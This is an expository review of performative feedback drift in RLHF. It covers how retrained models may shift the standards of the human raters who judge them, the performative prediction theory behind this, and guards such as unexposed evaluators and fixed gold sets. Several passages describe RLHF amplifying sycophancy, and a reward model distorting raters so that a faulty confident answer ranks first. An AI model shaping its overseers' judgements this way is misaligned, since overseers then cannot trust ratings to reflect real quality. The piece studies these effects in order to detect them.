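# Unexposed evaluators and fixed reference sets as guards against performative feedback drift

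## How retraining can change the ratings a model receives

Performative feedback drift is a change in raters' judgements caused by the model whose outputs they judge. Companies that build language models ask people to rate a model's answers, train the next version on those ratings, and then ask people to rate that version. By then, many of the raters have spent weeks or months reading answers from earlier versions, and they may have come to like what those versions do. If so, scores can rise without any gain in quality, or by more than the gain in quality justifies.

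### Once round the loop

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly or prefer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, divide it into three stages. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on a curated set of prompts and responses. Raters then compare outputs for the same prompt, and developers use those choices to train a reward model, which scores new outputs by predicting what raters would prefer. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model to earn higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the first-stage model. Developers rely on comparisons because fixed metrics evaluate language poorly, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives as the reason for the method's influence.

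Developers complete the feedback loop when they collect ratings on the new model's outputs. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses an existing preference dataset, from online RLHF, in which developers collect more preferences as training proceeds. Drift requires online RLHF, or at least several rounds of offline RLHF that share some raters.

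To turn choices into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives output A the score r(A) and output B the score r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. For a difference of 1, the formula gives 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should pick A. A difference of 2 gives 88 in 100, and equal scores give an even split. Scores of 12 and 11 would also give 73 in 100, because the formula uses only the difference. Training works in reverse, finding the scores that make the recorded choices most likely.

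The usual reading of the formula takes r as fixed. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that the standard method treats disagreement between raters as noise around one stable preference, noise that averages out as labels accumulate. A shift that many raters share does not average out, and the optimisation stage can enlarge it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) analysed this effect for one bias, the preference for answers that agree with the user. If that preference leads the reward model to give agreeing answers a higher average score, training against the reward model makes the language model agree more often. Their analysis takes the raters' bias as given, whereas in performative feedback drift the model can produce such a bias itself.

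### Predictions that move their target

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed the theory for this kind of loop in *Performative Prediction*. Their opening example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the applicant a high interest rate for that reason, and so makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative. Their theory centers on the distribution map D(θ), which takes a model's parameters θ and returns the distribution of data that appears once someone deploys that model. In RLHF, θ would stand for the reward model together with the language model trained against it, and D(θ) for the comparisons that raters produce after working with that language model. This application extends the 2020 paper, which tests its theory on simulated credit scoring.

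Retraining means finding the model with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model induced, deploying it, and repeating. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data its own deployment produces returns the same model.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if ρ = εβ/γ is below 1. Here the sensitivity ε measures how far the data move when the parameters move by one unit, the smoothness β measures how strongly the loss gradient responds to a change in the data, and the curvature γ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most ρ. Higher curvature lowers ρ because a shift in the data moves the minimum of a sharply curved loss less. With ρ = 0.5, the distance falls to an eighth or less in three rounds, while with ρ = 0.9 it can take 22 rounds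 to fall to a tenth.

Without such conditions, repeated retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's examples, the outcome is 1 when the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining switches the prediction between 0 and 1 forever.

Two of the theorem's assumptions fit language models and their raters badly. Large neural networks do not generally have a strongly convex loss, so the guarantee does not cover them. The basic framework also has no memory, which Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* means that the environment reacts to each model as though nobody had deployed one before. A rater who has spent a year with earlier versions does not react that way. Later work has added memory, and Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let preferences and outputs change together in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with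 Co-Evolving Human Preferences*.

Several papers from 2026 study the case where ρ exceeds 1. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding even an approximately stable model is then PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm. The result holds even when ρ is barely above 1, and even for a quadratic loss and a linear shift in the data.

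In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid this problem by letting the developer deploy models at random from a set. They show that a uniform mixture of the successive models from any no-regret algorithm is approximately stable, however people respond to predictions. A no-regret algorithm is a learning procedure whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) cut the number of deployments to roughly d·log(1/error), where d is the number of parameters, and show that for ρ up to and including 1 the developer can average a mixture of this kind into one stable model. Both results require a convex loss, and a deployment count proportional to d is of little practical use for a model with billions of parameters.

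### Why a stable point can be a bad one

Repeated retraining can converge to a bad model. Perdomo and colleagues compare the stable model with the performatively optimal one, which has the lowest loss on the data it induces, and show that the two are close when the data respond weakly enough to the model. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a problem in which the only stable point is the worst model available once ε exceeds γ/(2β). Since retraining converges for any ε below γ/β, it converges quickly to the worst model whenever ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β.

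With human ratings, the loss measures only how well the model predicts its raters, so neither stability nor optimality depends on whether the preferred answer is right. In the 2020 paper's coin example, a feature tilts the odds of the coin by μ, and the prediction θ tilts them by a further εθ. With μ and ε both at 0.2, retraining from zero gives 0.2, 0.24, 0.248 and settles at 0.25, while the optimal prediction is 0.33. The optimum is higher because a more extreme prediction makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. A reward model could in principle lower its loss the same way, by making its raters more predictable.

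In an invented example, raters compare a careful answer with a confident one that contains a mistake. Before anyone has worked with the model, raters value the careful answer at 1.5 and the confident one at 1, so by the Bradley–Terry formula 62 in 100 choose the careful answer. The example assumes that a high predicted score for the confident style leads the trained model to use it more, that raters grow used to it, and that this adds half of the predicted score to their own valuation. The careful style has no such effect and stays at 1.5. Whether raters really respond this way is an empirical question.

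| Reward model | Predicted score, confident answer | Raters' score after deployment | Prediction error | Raters choosing the confident answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| After one retraining | 1.50 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 56% |
| After two retrainings | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 | 59% |
| Stable point | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 62% |

After two retrainings, the reward model ranks the faulty answer first. Its prediction error halves each time, which a developer would ordinarily take as a sign of improvement. At the stable point, the model predicts the ratings perfectly because it has changed how the raters score, even though the answer still contains the mistake.

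The arithmetic follows Hardt (2026). *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* treats an outcome as the sum of a stable signal s, which does not depend on the model, and the model's own prediction multiplied by b. When b is below 1, plain retraining settles at s/(1 − b), here 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. If b is the same for every item, the stable point rescales the signal without changing the ranking. With b = 0.5 for both answers, the careful one would settle at 3 and stay ahead. Hardt also proves that a heavy enough penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge to the direction of the stable signal, even when the model's influence is far stronger than the signal. The ranking flips in the table because b differs between the answers, and Hardt notes that the stable point need not line up with the signal when the influence is uneven. There is no obvious reason to expect raters to get used to every feature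 of an answer at the same rate.

Hardt also shows that b can be calculated from three successive models. The confident answer's predicted scores are 1, 1.5 and 1.75, so they rise by 0.5 and then by 0.25. Dividing the second rise by the first gives b = 0.5, and the original valuation is 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 1. If nothing else changed raters' opinions, a developer could calculate their original opinions from the training record. But if new rating instructions, issued after the first retraining, add 0.25 to confident answers, the scores become 1, 1.5 and 2, and the same calculation wrongly gives b = 1 and an original valuation of 0.5. Hardt gives the same warning about any influence that varies over time.

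### Drift with other causes

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the field, separates exogenous shifts, which would happen without the model, from endogenous shifts, which follow from its deployment. Its example of an exogenous shift is an ageing population in hospital data. Rating programmes have exogenous shifts too. Raters get tired. A contractor may replace part of its staff, which changes the average judgement even though no individual has changed their mind. The developer may also rewrite the guidelines, so that people with the same tastes as before are answering a different question.

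The evidence on how much these matter is thin. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that strain from long or distressing work could push many raters in the same direction, in which case collecting more labels would not remove the bias. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and say that most public evidence of such strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling rather than from preference ranking. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators in two datasets reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Staff turnover changes the rater pool in a different way, but the figure suggests that results can depend heavily on who is in the pool. Individual labels can also be unreliable without any drift. In the experiments of *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), annotators failed to notice when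 their preferences had been swapped.

Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, put both kinds of shift into one formula. The data at round t come from the mixture

(1 − α)·D(θ) + α·P,

where P is a distribution that the model cannot affect and α is its share; both may change from round to round. Outside data make the loop easier to stabilise. If α is never below one half, retraining tolerates twice the sensitivity that the 2020 theorem allows. It then follows the stable point as that point moves, provided that P changes slowly. For someone trying to interpret a rise in ratings, though, α is the unknown, and a table of scores by date does not reveal it.

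To detect performative drift, researchers would compare the ratings people give after working with a model with the ratings the same people would have given on the same day, under the same instructions, without that work. By this standard, if a new version writes longer answers and the length tires raters, their fatigue counts as model-caused because it would not have occurred otherwise. Researchers can observe only one of these two sets of ratings, so each guard against drift is a way of approximating the other. Few researchers have tried these guards on language models that are repeatedly retrained, so much of the evidence comes from annotation experiments, educational testing and medical risk scores.

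Developers can guard against performative feedback drift in four ways. They can randomise which raters see the model's suggestions and compare the two groups' ratings. The difference measures the suggestion effect, which is the change in a rating caused by showing the rater a suggestion while they decide. Developers can also have raters rescore anchor outputs, which are stored outputs from an earlier version of the model, to see whether the same text now gets a different score. They can bring in unexposed evaluators, who have neither used the model under test nor rated its outputs. Finally, they can hold out a gold set of test items whose correct answers or preferred responses they fixed before the model could influence them.

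## Whether working with a model changes how people judge it

Developers need guards against drift only if working with a model changes how people judge it later. An exposure effect is a lasting change in a person's judgements caused by earlier work with a model. Unlike the suggestion effect, it persists when the rater decides without a suggestion on the screen. To test for it directly, researchers would randomly assign people to work with a model or not, then have both groups rate the same outputs some weeks later.

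Three studies come close to this design. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had people classify faces and moving dots and showed them an AI system's answer after each one. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had people ask a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather confide in an AI or a human, before and after they talked to one.

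The table gives the main changes as Cohen's d, a change divided by a standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The three teams calculated it differently, so the values are only roughly comparable.

| Study | People | Contact with the AI | What people judged | Change (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glickman and Sharot, faces | 50 | 300 trials | Faces, before seeing the AI's answer | 0.84 |
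| Glickman and Sharot, dots (follow-up) | 50 | Five blocks of trials | Moving dots, before seeing the AI's answer | 0.72 |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Five daily chats | The chatbot's competence | 0.15 per session |
| Akbulut and colleagues | 992 | Five daily chats | How appropriate its responses were | 0.00 per session |
| Shi and colleagues, experiments | 529 | One five-minute chat | How well an AI gives emotional support | 0.91 |
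| Shi and colleagues, month-long study | 981 | Daily chats for 28 days | Whether to choose an AI for personal matters | 0.12 |

### Judgements made before the AI's answer appears

Of the three teams, only Glickman and Sharot measured judgements that have a right answer. In their first experiment, 50 people saw arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and decided whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the arrays were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" for 53% of all arrays. A neural network trained on these answers classified 65% of new arrays as sad. Noise in the human answers explains much of the increase. When the researchers instead used correct labels with a 3% tilt towards sad, the network's bias stayed at 3%. With random labels and the same tilt, it classified every array as sad.

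A new group of 50 people then worked with the biased network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. They switched in about a third of the cases where the network disagreed, which is a suggestion effect. Their first answers also shifted over time, which is an exposure effect. They called 49.9% of arrays sad at baseline and 61.4% in the last block with the network, by which point they had taken on about three quarters of its bias.

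People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's showed no such change (51.5%, against 50.6% at baseline). The share of sad answers in the last block reached only 55.3% when the researchers told participants that the network was a human, and 54.6% when they passed off human answers as an AI's. So both the network's stronger bias and the belief that an AI was answering contributed to the change. Preference raters usually know that they are judging a model.

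In the second experiment, Glickman and Sharot asked people what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. One algorithm overestimated the percentage by 25 points on average. While working with it for 30 trials, participants overestimated by 2.7 points in their first answers, compared with 0.6 at baseline. In a longer follow-up, the bias averaged 5.0 points and grew from block to block. Participants said that an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although both had shifted their answers by the same amount. Raters may therefore be sincere but wrong when a developer asks whether a model has changed their standards.

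These experiments show that people carry a bias from one trial to the next. They provide little evidence of how long the bias lasts, because participants gave these answers between exposures. Participants also judged faces and dots rather than the AI's outputs. Someone who has picked up a model's errors would presumably rate those errors more highly, but the experiments did not test this.

### What people come to think of a chatbot

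Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of three chatbots. One had summaries of earlier conversations, another had a profile from an intake survey, and the third had no personal information. In all three groups, ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness rose by about 0.14 points per session, and feelings of closeness rose by 0.15. Since personalisation made no reliable difference to these trends, the researchers attribute them to repeated exposure. But because every participant used a chatbot, they cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of other things that changed during the week. For example, participants discussed a new topic each day and grew familiar with the questionnaire. The analysis also excludes the roughly one in ten participants who dropped out.

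Participants' opinion of the chatbot improved over the five days, but their ratings of how appropriate its responses were did not change. These ratings are the study's closest measure to a preference rating, so the result is weak evidence against a quick exposure effect. It is weak because each session produced new responses on a new topic, and a steady average could hide a change in standards. Five days is also short compared with months of rating work.

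In two experiments, Shi and colleagues asked participants whether they would rather share a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text chat with one or the other, regardless of their choice. The AI was GPT-4o in one experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. The AI chat had this effect even on people who had first chosen a human.

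Participants made that choice immediately after the chat, so the month-long study says more about persistence. In collaboration with OpenAI, the team had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Participants could choose both. The change depended heavily on the topic, which the researchers assigned at random:

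| Assigned topic | Would choose an AI at the start | Would choose an AI after 28 days |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% |

A month of daily contact on non-personal topics left the preference almost unchanged. If rating work has a similar effect, someone who spends a year judging a model's code may change their standards for code but keep their old ones for advice. The groups' initial preferences differed more than one would expect from random assignment, though Shi and colleagues adjusted for this when comparing the groups.

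Neither part of this research had people rate the same outputs twice, but the two experiments suggest how a change in attitude could affect ratings. Among participants who talked to the AI, those who had asked for an AI found the conversation more empathic and enjoyable than those who had asked for a human. Yet the AI's messages to the two groups did not differ in empathy when the researchers scored them with a language model. If contact makes people favour AI, and people who favour AI rate equally good responses higher, then contact should raise ratings. The second premise is the weak one, because the researchers assigned the partner but participants chose their own preference, and people who prefer an AI may rate more generously for other reasons.

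### Stable preferences after two years of heavier use

The largest body of evidence for stability comes from *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which re-recruited 530 of the 1,500 people from 75 countries who had rated language models for the PRISM dataset in 2023. Each had also written a few sentences about how an AI should behave. Between November 2023 and September 2025, the share of the 530 who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%. The share who had never used one fell from 19.4% to 2.1%, which makes unexposed evaluators harder to recruit.

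Despite this, 92.0% agreed that their 2023 statement still reflected their preferences when the researchers showed it to them. Just under half edited the text, usually lightly. When the researchers grouped the statements by theme, only the wish for personalised guidance had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8%.

People can keep the same stated preference and still change their ratings, because a general statement does not set the standard for a given score. Suppose someone wrote in 2023 that they wanted clear and accurate answers. After two years with better models, they may expect more clarity and give 60 points to an answer that would once have earned 70. Or they may have grown used to a chatty style and stopped marking it down. In both cases they could still agree with the 2023 statement. Agreeing with one's own earlier words is also easier than writing new ones,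 so the question probably biased answers toward stability.

Features that people may not think to mention also affect their ratings. When participants in PRISM-X chose among opening responses, each additional 100 characters multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 1.57. An automated grader also scored the conversations for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement and flattery. With length held constant, each additional point on the ten-point sycophancy scale was associated with 2.25 more points on the 100-point preference scale. A rater's susceptibility to length or flattery could change while their statement stayed the same.

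Participants scored and ranked the same four conversations in one sitting, yet the top-scored conversation was also the top-ranked one in only 68.8% of trials. Any comparison across two years would have to allow for this inconsistency. Although participants used a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect" in both 2023 and 2025, the average scores can't show whether their judgment changed, because in 2025 they rated new conversations with different models. A change in the average could come from the models or from the raters.

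### The case that exposure is learning

Working with a model can improve a rater's judgement. After months with a model, a rater may know that it invents references and start checking them. In Glickman and Sharot's dot experiment, working with an accurate algorithm reduced participants' average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. In the longer follow-up, the error fell by 3.6 points on average, and participants improved from block to block. Participants gave these estimates before they saw the algorithm's, so they had not simply copied it.

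In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) argue that raters need accurate beliefs about what an agent can do. Their example is a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who believes the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road. A car trained on that preference may go over the edge if it drives imperfectly.

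The paper also proves that if the labeler misjudges the value of one action by δ, the trained agent loses at most δ/(1 − γ) in expected return, where γ is the factor that discounts reward at each further step into the future. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 can reduce expected return by up to 10. The proof assumes noiseless preferences and a policy that stores a separate choice for every state, which no language model does.

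Dandekar and colleagues went beyond these assumptions by simulating an agent in a small grid with cliffs. They varied how often the agent moved at random and how often the labeler believed it did. A correct belief gave the best result at three of the four levels of randomness. When the agent moved at random half the time, its average return was −7.4 if the labeler knew this and −8.5 if the labeler believed it never moved at random.

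They then tested human labelers, who watched a simulated car drive well, watched it drift and crash, or watched nothing. All of them then compared pairs of clips in which one car drove faster and the other more cautiously. Every clip showed legal driving. In groups of 46, those who had watched the crash favored caution more than those who had watched the good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from participants who had watched nothing. The analysis included only answers that participants gave with extreme confidence.

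This is the most direct evidence that seeing an agent's behaviour changes people's later choices between its outputs, which the chatbot studies did not test. The evidence comes from driving clips, and participants made their choices soon after watching a single video, so it is unclear whether the effect would last or appear with text.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend that developers show labelers the agent's current behaviour before collecting preferences, and repeat this as training proceeds. The examples must represent what the agent does, because a developer who hides the agent's failures would be manipulating the labels. If this advice is right, developers who rely on evaluators with no experience of the model give up useful knowledge.

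How much they give up depends on the task. The argument works best when a label depends partly on predicting what the agent will do next, as with the car on the cliff road or an AI agent halfway through a long job. A finished answer to a factual question is right or wrong whatever else the model can do. Experience with the model may help a rater find a mistake in the answer, but may also lead them to trust the model and skip the check.

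Teaching raters to judge in a particular way can also make their labels more consistent without making them more useful. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people to follow the rule that a learning algorithm assumes they follow. One of the two rules, partial return, adds up the points a vehicle earns in a clip. The other, regret, measures how far the vehicle's moves fall short of the best possible ones.

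In their delivery game, each move loses 1 point, a coin adds 1 and the goal adds 50. Suppose one clip shows three moves away from the goal that collect two coins, and another shows three moves straight towards it. The partial returns are −1 and −3, so the first clip ranks higher by partial return. But the detour leaves the vehicle six moves further from the goal than the direct route does and gains only two coins. Its regret is therefore 4, against 0 for the direct route, so the second clip ranks higher under the regret rule.

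Training brought people's labels closer to whichever rule the researchers taught, with ten people in each group. Labels from the regret group produced good reward functions more often than labels from a control group that had learned only the game, while labels from the partial-return group produced comparatively poor ones. When the researchers taught the rules in one game and collected labels in another, only the partial-return training carried over. They suspect that applying regret in an unfamiliar game tired people out.

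Raters can begin to match an algorithm's assumptions more closely without giving it better information. The same may be true of raters who become more predictable because they have worked with a model.

### Telling learning from distortion

To tell whether working with a model has improved people's judgment or distorted it, researchers need a measure of quality that does not come from those people's ratings. In the dot experiment, Glickman and Sharot knew the correct percentages, but a single accuracy figure would have missed the biased algorithm's influence, which appeared only in the direction of people's errors. After working with the algorithm, people overestimated more than before, although the average size of their errors did not differ significantly from baseline.

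An invented example shows how such a test could work for text. Raters see 100 correct answers and 100 answers with a known mistake, once before and once after a month with a model:

| | Correct answers approved | Faulty answers approved | Overall approval | Answers judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 40 | 65% | 75% |
| After, if distorted | 95 | 60 | 77.5% | 67.5% |
| After, if improved | 95 | 30 | 62.5% | 82.5% |

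Distortion raises the approval rate here, and learning lowers it. A developer who saw only the overall rate would draw the wrong conclusion in both cases.

Testing raters on another model's answers would also help. Raters who have learned to spot a kind of mistake should spot it there too, whereas those who have only grown used to one model should be more forgiving of that model's habits. A comparison group should spend the month rating a different model, because practice alone might improve anyone's judgement. Some changes will still be hard to classify, such as a new preference for bullet points. An answer key can't be used to determine whether raters have discovered that lists are easier to read or have just got used to them.

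### The same raters across successive versions

None of these studies followed the same raters through successive retrained versions of a model. PRISM-X comes closest, with a single round of training. Kirk and colleagues trained Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B on the 2023 ratings. One version learned from everyone's ratings together, and another also learned settings for each person. In blind comparisons, the returning participants judged both against the original model and a version that received personal information in its prompt.

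Participants preferred the opening response of the individually tuned model in 31.8% of trials, the jointly tuned model in 28.5%, the original in 22.0% and the prompted model in 17.7%. The two tuned models also wrote longer responses and scored half a point higher on the ten-point sycophancy scale. When the researchers adjusted for length, the individually tuned model kept a significant advantage over the original, but the jointly tuned model's advantage shrank considerably.

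These results show how one round of ratings changes a model, but not how the retrained model changes its raters, because participants encountered it only in the final experiment and nobody trained another version on their new ratings. Glickman and Sharot measured how a network trained on human answers changed the people who worked with it, but they used different people at each stage and did not retrain the network on the changed answers. A full test would take the same raters through at least two rounds of retraining and compare them with a group that had worked with none of the versions.

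## What a rise in ratings can consist of

When raters score a new version of a model higher than the old one, better answers are only one possible reason. The reasons are easier to keep apart if one writes the rating of an output as a sum:

rating = true quality + persuasive error + leniency shift + taste shift + suggestion effect + noise

True quality is the score an output deserves under a fixed standard. The persuasive error term is the number of points the output gains from faults that raters approve of, whether or not they have worked with the model. One such fault is an invented reference that looks genuine.

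A leniency shift is a change in a rater's standard that moves the scores of all outputs by about the same amount. It is negative if raters become harsher. A taste shift is a change in raters' preferences that favours one version's features over another's, for example if raters have come to like the new version's bullet points. Working with the model can cause either shift, but so can new instructions or a change of staff. The suggestion effect is the number of points that a visible suggestion, such as a proposed score, adds to the rating.

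Noise is variation that averages out over many ratings, but some disagreement does not. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) traces variation in human ratings to lapses in attention, real differences in how people read the task, and forced choices, where a rater finds several options reasonable but must pick one. Lapses are mostly noise. But if most raters who would accept either 60 or 70 pick 70, their average will stay closer to 70 however many ratings are collected.

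Psychometrics, the study of measurement by tests and ratings, has a similar formula. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the many-facet Rasch model to compare language models with people as raters of hateful comments. It gives the odds that a rater answers a survey question with response k rather than the next lower one:

log(odds) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

Here θ is the hatefulness of the comment, δ the difficulty of the question, α the severity of the rater and τₖ the threshold for response k. A leniency shift corresponds to a change in α, which affects every comment alike. Sachdeva and Boudol add a term for each combination of rater and question to find raters who are unusually severe on particular questions. A taste shift would be a similar term for each combination of rater and model version. The Rasch formula adds its terms in log-odds, which have no upper limit, so adding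 them in points on a 100-point scale is an approximation that gets worse near the ends of the scale.

### Why two sets of ratings cannot separate the parts

Developers usually have version 1's ratings from its raters at the time and version 2's ratings from its current raters. Even with the noise averaged out, the rise is one number with five unknown parts. A 19-point rise could come entirely from better quality, or from a 6-point loss of quality combined with a 25-point increase in leniency. Using the same raters for both versions does not help, because their standards may have changed in between.

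Linacre (2013), in *Disconnected Subsets, Guttman Patterns and Data Connectivity*, explains the problem with a small test. Two people answer items 1 and 2, two others answer items 3 and 4, and each person gets one item right. All four have the same score, but they are equally able only if the two pairs of items are equally hard. Nobody answered items from both pairs, so the data cannot show whether the pairs are equally hard. An analyst can assume equal difficulty or equal ability, but Linacre warns that such assumptions are always somewhat arbitrary. Developers comparing ratings of two versions of a model usually assume that the raters have not changed, even though they need to find out whether that is true.

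To link the two sets of ratings, someone has to judge the same outputs on both occasions, or outputs from both versions on one occasion. Sachdeva and Boudol built a similar link from 70 comments, each with more than 200 human annotations. They fixed the comments' hatefulness at the values from the human ratings, which let them estimate how severe each language model was as a rater on the human scale.

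Researchers in education and health met the same problem when people rated themselves. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues, in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a programme designed to make them less so. In interviews, they said the programme had helped. The researchers suspected that participants now applied a stricter standard to themselves, and proposed asking them afterwards how dogmatic they had been before. Participants would then give both ratings by the same standard, although the rating of their earlier selves would depend on memory. Raters of a language model can reread version 1's stored answers instead of relying on memory.

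Health researchers call such changes response shift. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* distinguishes recalibration, a change in a person's internal standards, from reprioritisation, a change in how much the parts of a concept matter to them. Recalibration resembles a leniency shift, and reprioritisation resembles a taste shift. People may also redefine the concept. For example, a rater who once took "helpful" to mean complete may now take it to mean brief.

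### An invented example

In this invented example, fresh raters who saw no suggestions gave version 1 an average of 50 points out of 100. Experienced raters who see suggestions now give version 2 an average of 69. Of the 19-point rise, 4 points come from quality, 3 from persuasive error, 5 from leniency, 3 from taste and 4 from the effect of suggestions. Each further comparison removes one of these parts.

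| Comparison | Version 1 | Version 2 | Rise | Part removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ratings | 50 | 69 | 19 | None |
| Suggestions hidden | 50 | 65 | 15 | Suggestion effect, 4 |
| Experienced raters also re-rate version 1 | 55 | 65 | 10 | Leniency shift, 5 |
| Unexposed raters score both versions | 50 | 57 | 7 | Taste shift, 3 |
| Verified answers | 44 | 48 | 4 | Persuasive error, 3 |

Every subtraction depends on assumptions. When the developer hides the suggestions, version 2's score falls by 4 points. Attributing this drop to the suggestions assumes that the raters with and without them are otherwise alike, which random assignment achieves on average. It also assumes that raters without suggestions judge as though they had never seen any. A rater who remembers the scores the model suggested yesterday may still follow them today.

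Experienced raters now give version 1 a score of 55, 5 points more than before. Subtracting those points from version 2's score assumes that the change on version 1 is entirely due to leniency. But raters could have become 7 points more lenient while taking 2 points off version 1 for its lack of bullet points and giving version 2 one extra point for having them. The scores would still be 55 and 65, and the remaining rise of 10 would still contain 3 points of taste, but the estimate of 5 points for leniency would be 2 points too low.

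Raters should not know which version they are scoring either. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six language models after reading a description that matched, overstated or understated its capability. Those who read an overstated description began with a higher opinion of the model than those who read an understated one. The gap narrowed over three tasks but did not close, even though the description made no difference to the quality of the work. Participants rated the model as a whole, so the effect on scores for single answers could be smaller. In the example, if raters scored the newer version higher because of its name, the rise would look like a taste shift.

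Unexposed raters, who have neither used the model nor rated its outputs, give the two versions 50 and 57. Attributing the 3-point drop in the rise to a shift in taste assumes that these raters have the same tastes the original raters had at the start. But people who have avoided one model may still have picked up standards from others. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. On their first recorded vote, people who arrived in 2024 judged the same unchanged models more harshly than people who had arrived in 2023. The rise of 7 stays the same if newcomers are equally harsh on both versions, but changes if they have come to like bullet points through using other models.

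Finally, the developer compares the versions on questions with verified answers. The comparison shows that version 1's original rating of 50 includes 6 points for faults that raters approved, and version 2's 57 includes 9. These figures are reliable only if the verified answers are correct and the questions resemble the rest of the model's work. The developer must also convert correct answers into points on the raters' scale, since a version that answers 4% more questions correctly has not necessarily improved by 4 points.

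### When the parts interact

The sum also assumes that no part depends on another. Judging by evidence from medicine, the suggestion effect may depend on the rater's experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans with and without an AI system's findings. Without the findings, inexperienced readers called 63% of one group of cases unremarkable. When the system wrongly flagged an aneurysm in these cases, they called 23% unremarkable. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both conditions.

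That result rests on 30 readings per group, but a study of mammograms is consistent with it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. When a suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Experience with a model differs from medical experience, but it too could change how readily raters follow suggestions.

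Suppose that unexposed raters in the invented example follow suggestions more readily than experienced ones:

| Raters | Version 2, suggestions hidden | Version 2, suggestions shown | Suggestion effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | 57 | 67 | 10 |
| Experienced | 65 | 69 | 4 |

A developer who measured the suggestion effect on unexposed raters would subtract 10 points for it from the rise of 19, then 5 for leniency, 3 for taste and 3 for persuasive error. That would leave −2, so a real gain of 4 points would look like a loss of 2. To avoid this, the developer has to measure the suggestion effect on the same kind of raters whose scores they want to correct.

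The measured effect of exposure also depends on whether raters see suggestions. Experienced raters score version 2 higher than unexposed raters do by 8 points without suggestions, but by only 2 points with them. A developer who tested for exposure effects with suggestions on could conclude that working with the model had hardly changed the raters.

### What pairwise comparison cancels

Many developers ask raters to choose between two outputs instead of scoring each one. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a leniency shift of c points cancels:

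(r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves the same for rankings of any number of answers. The shift can differ between prompts, as long as it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. The paper also proves that two reward functions that differ only by such a shift have the same optimal policy in RLHF's constrained training problem. A pure leniency shift therefore changes neither the comparisons nor the model that training on them aims to produce.

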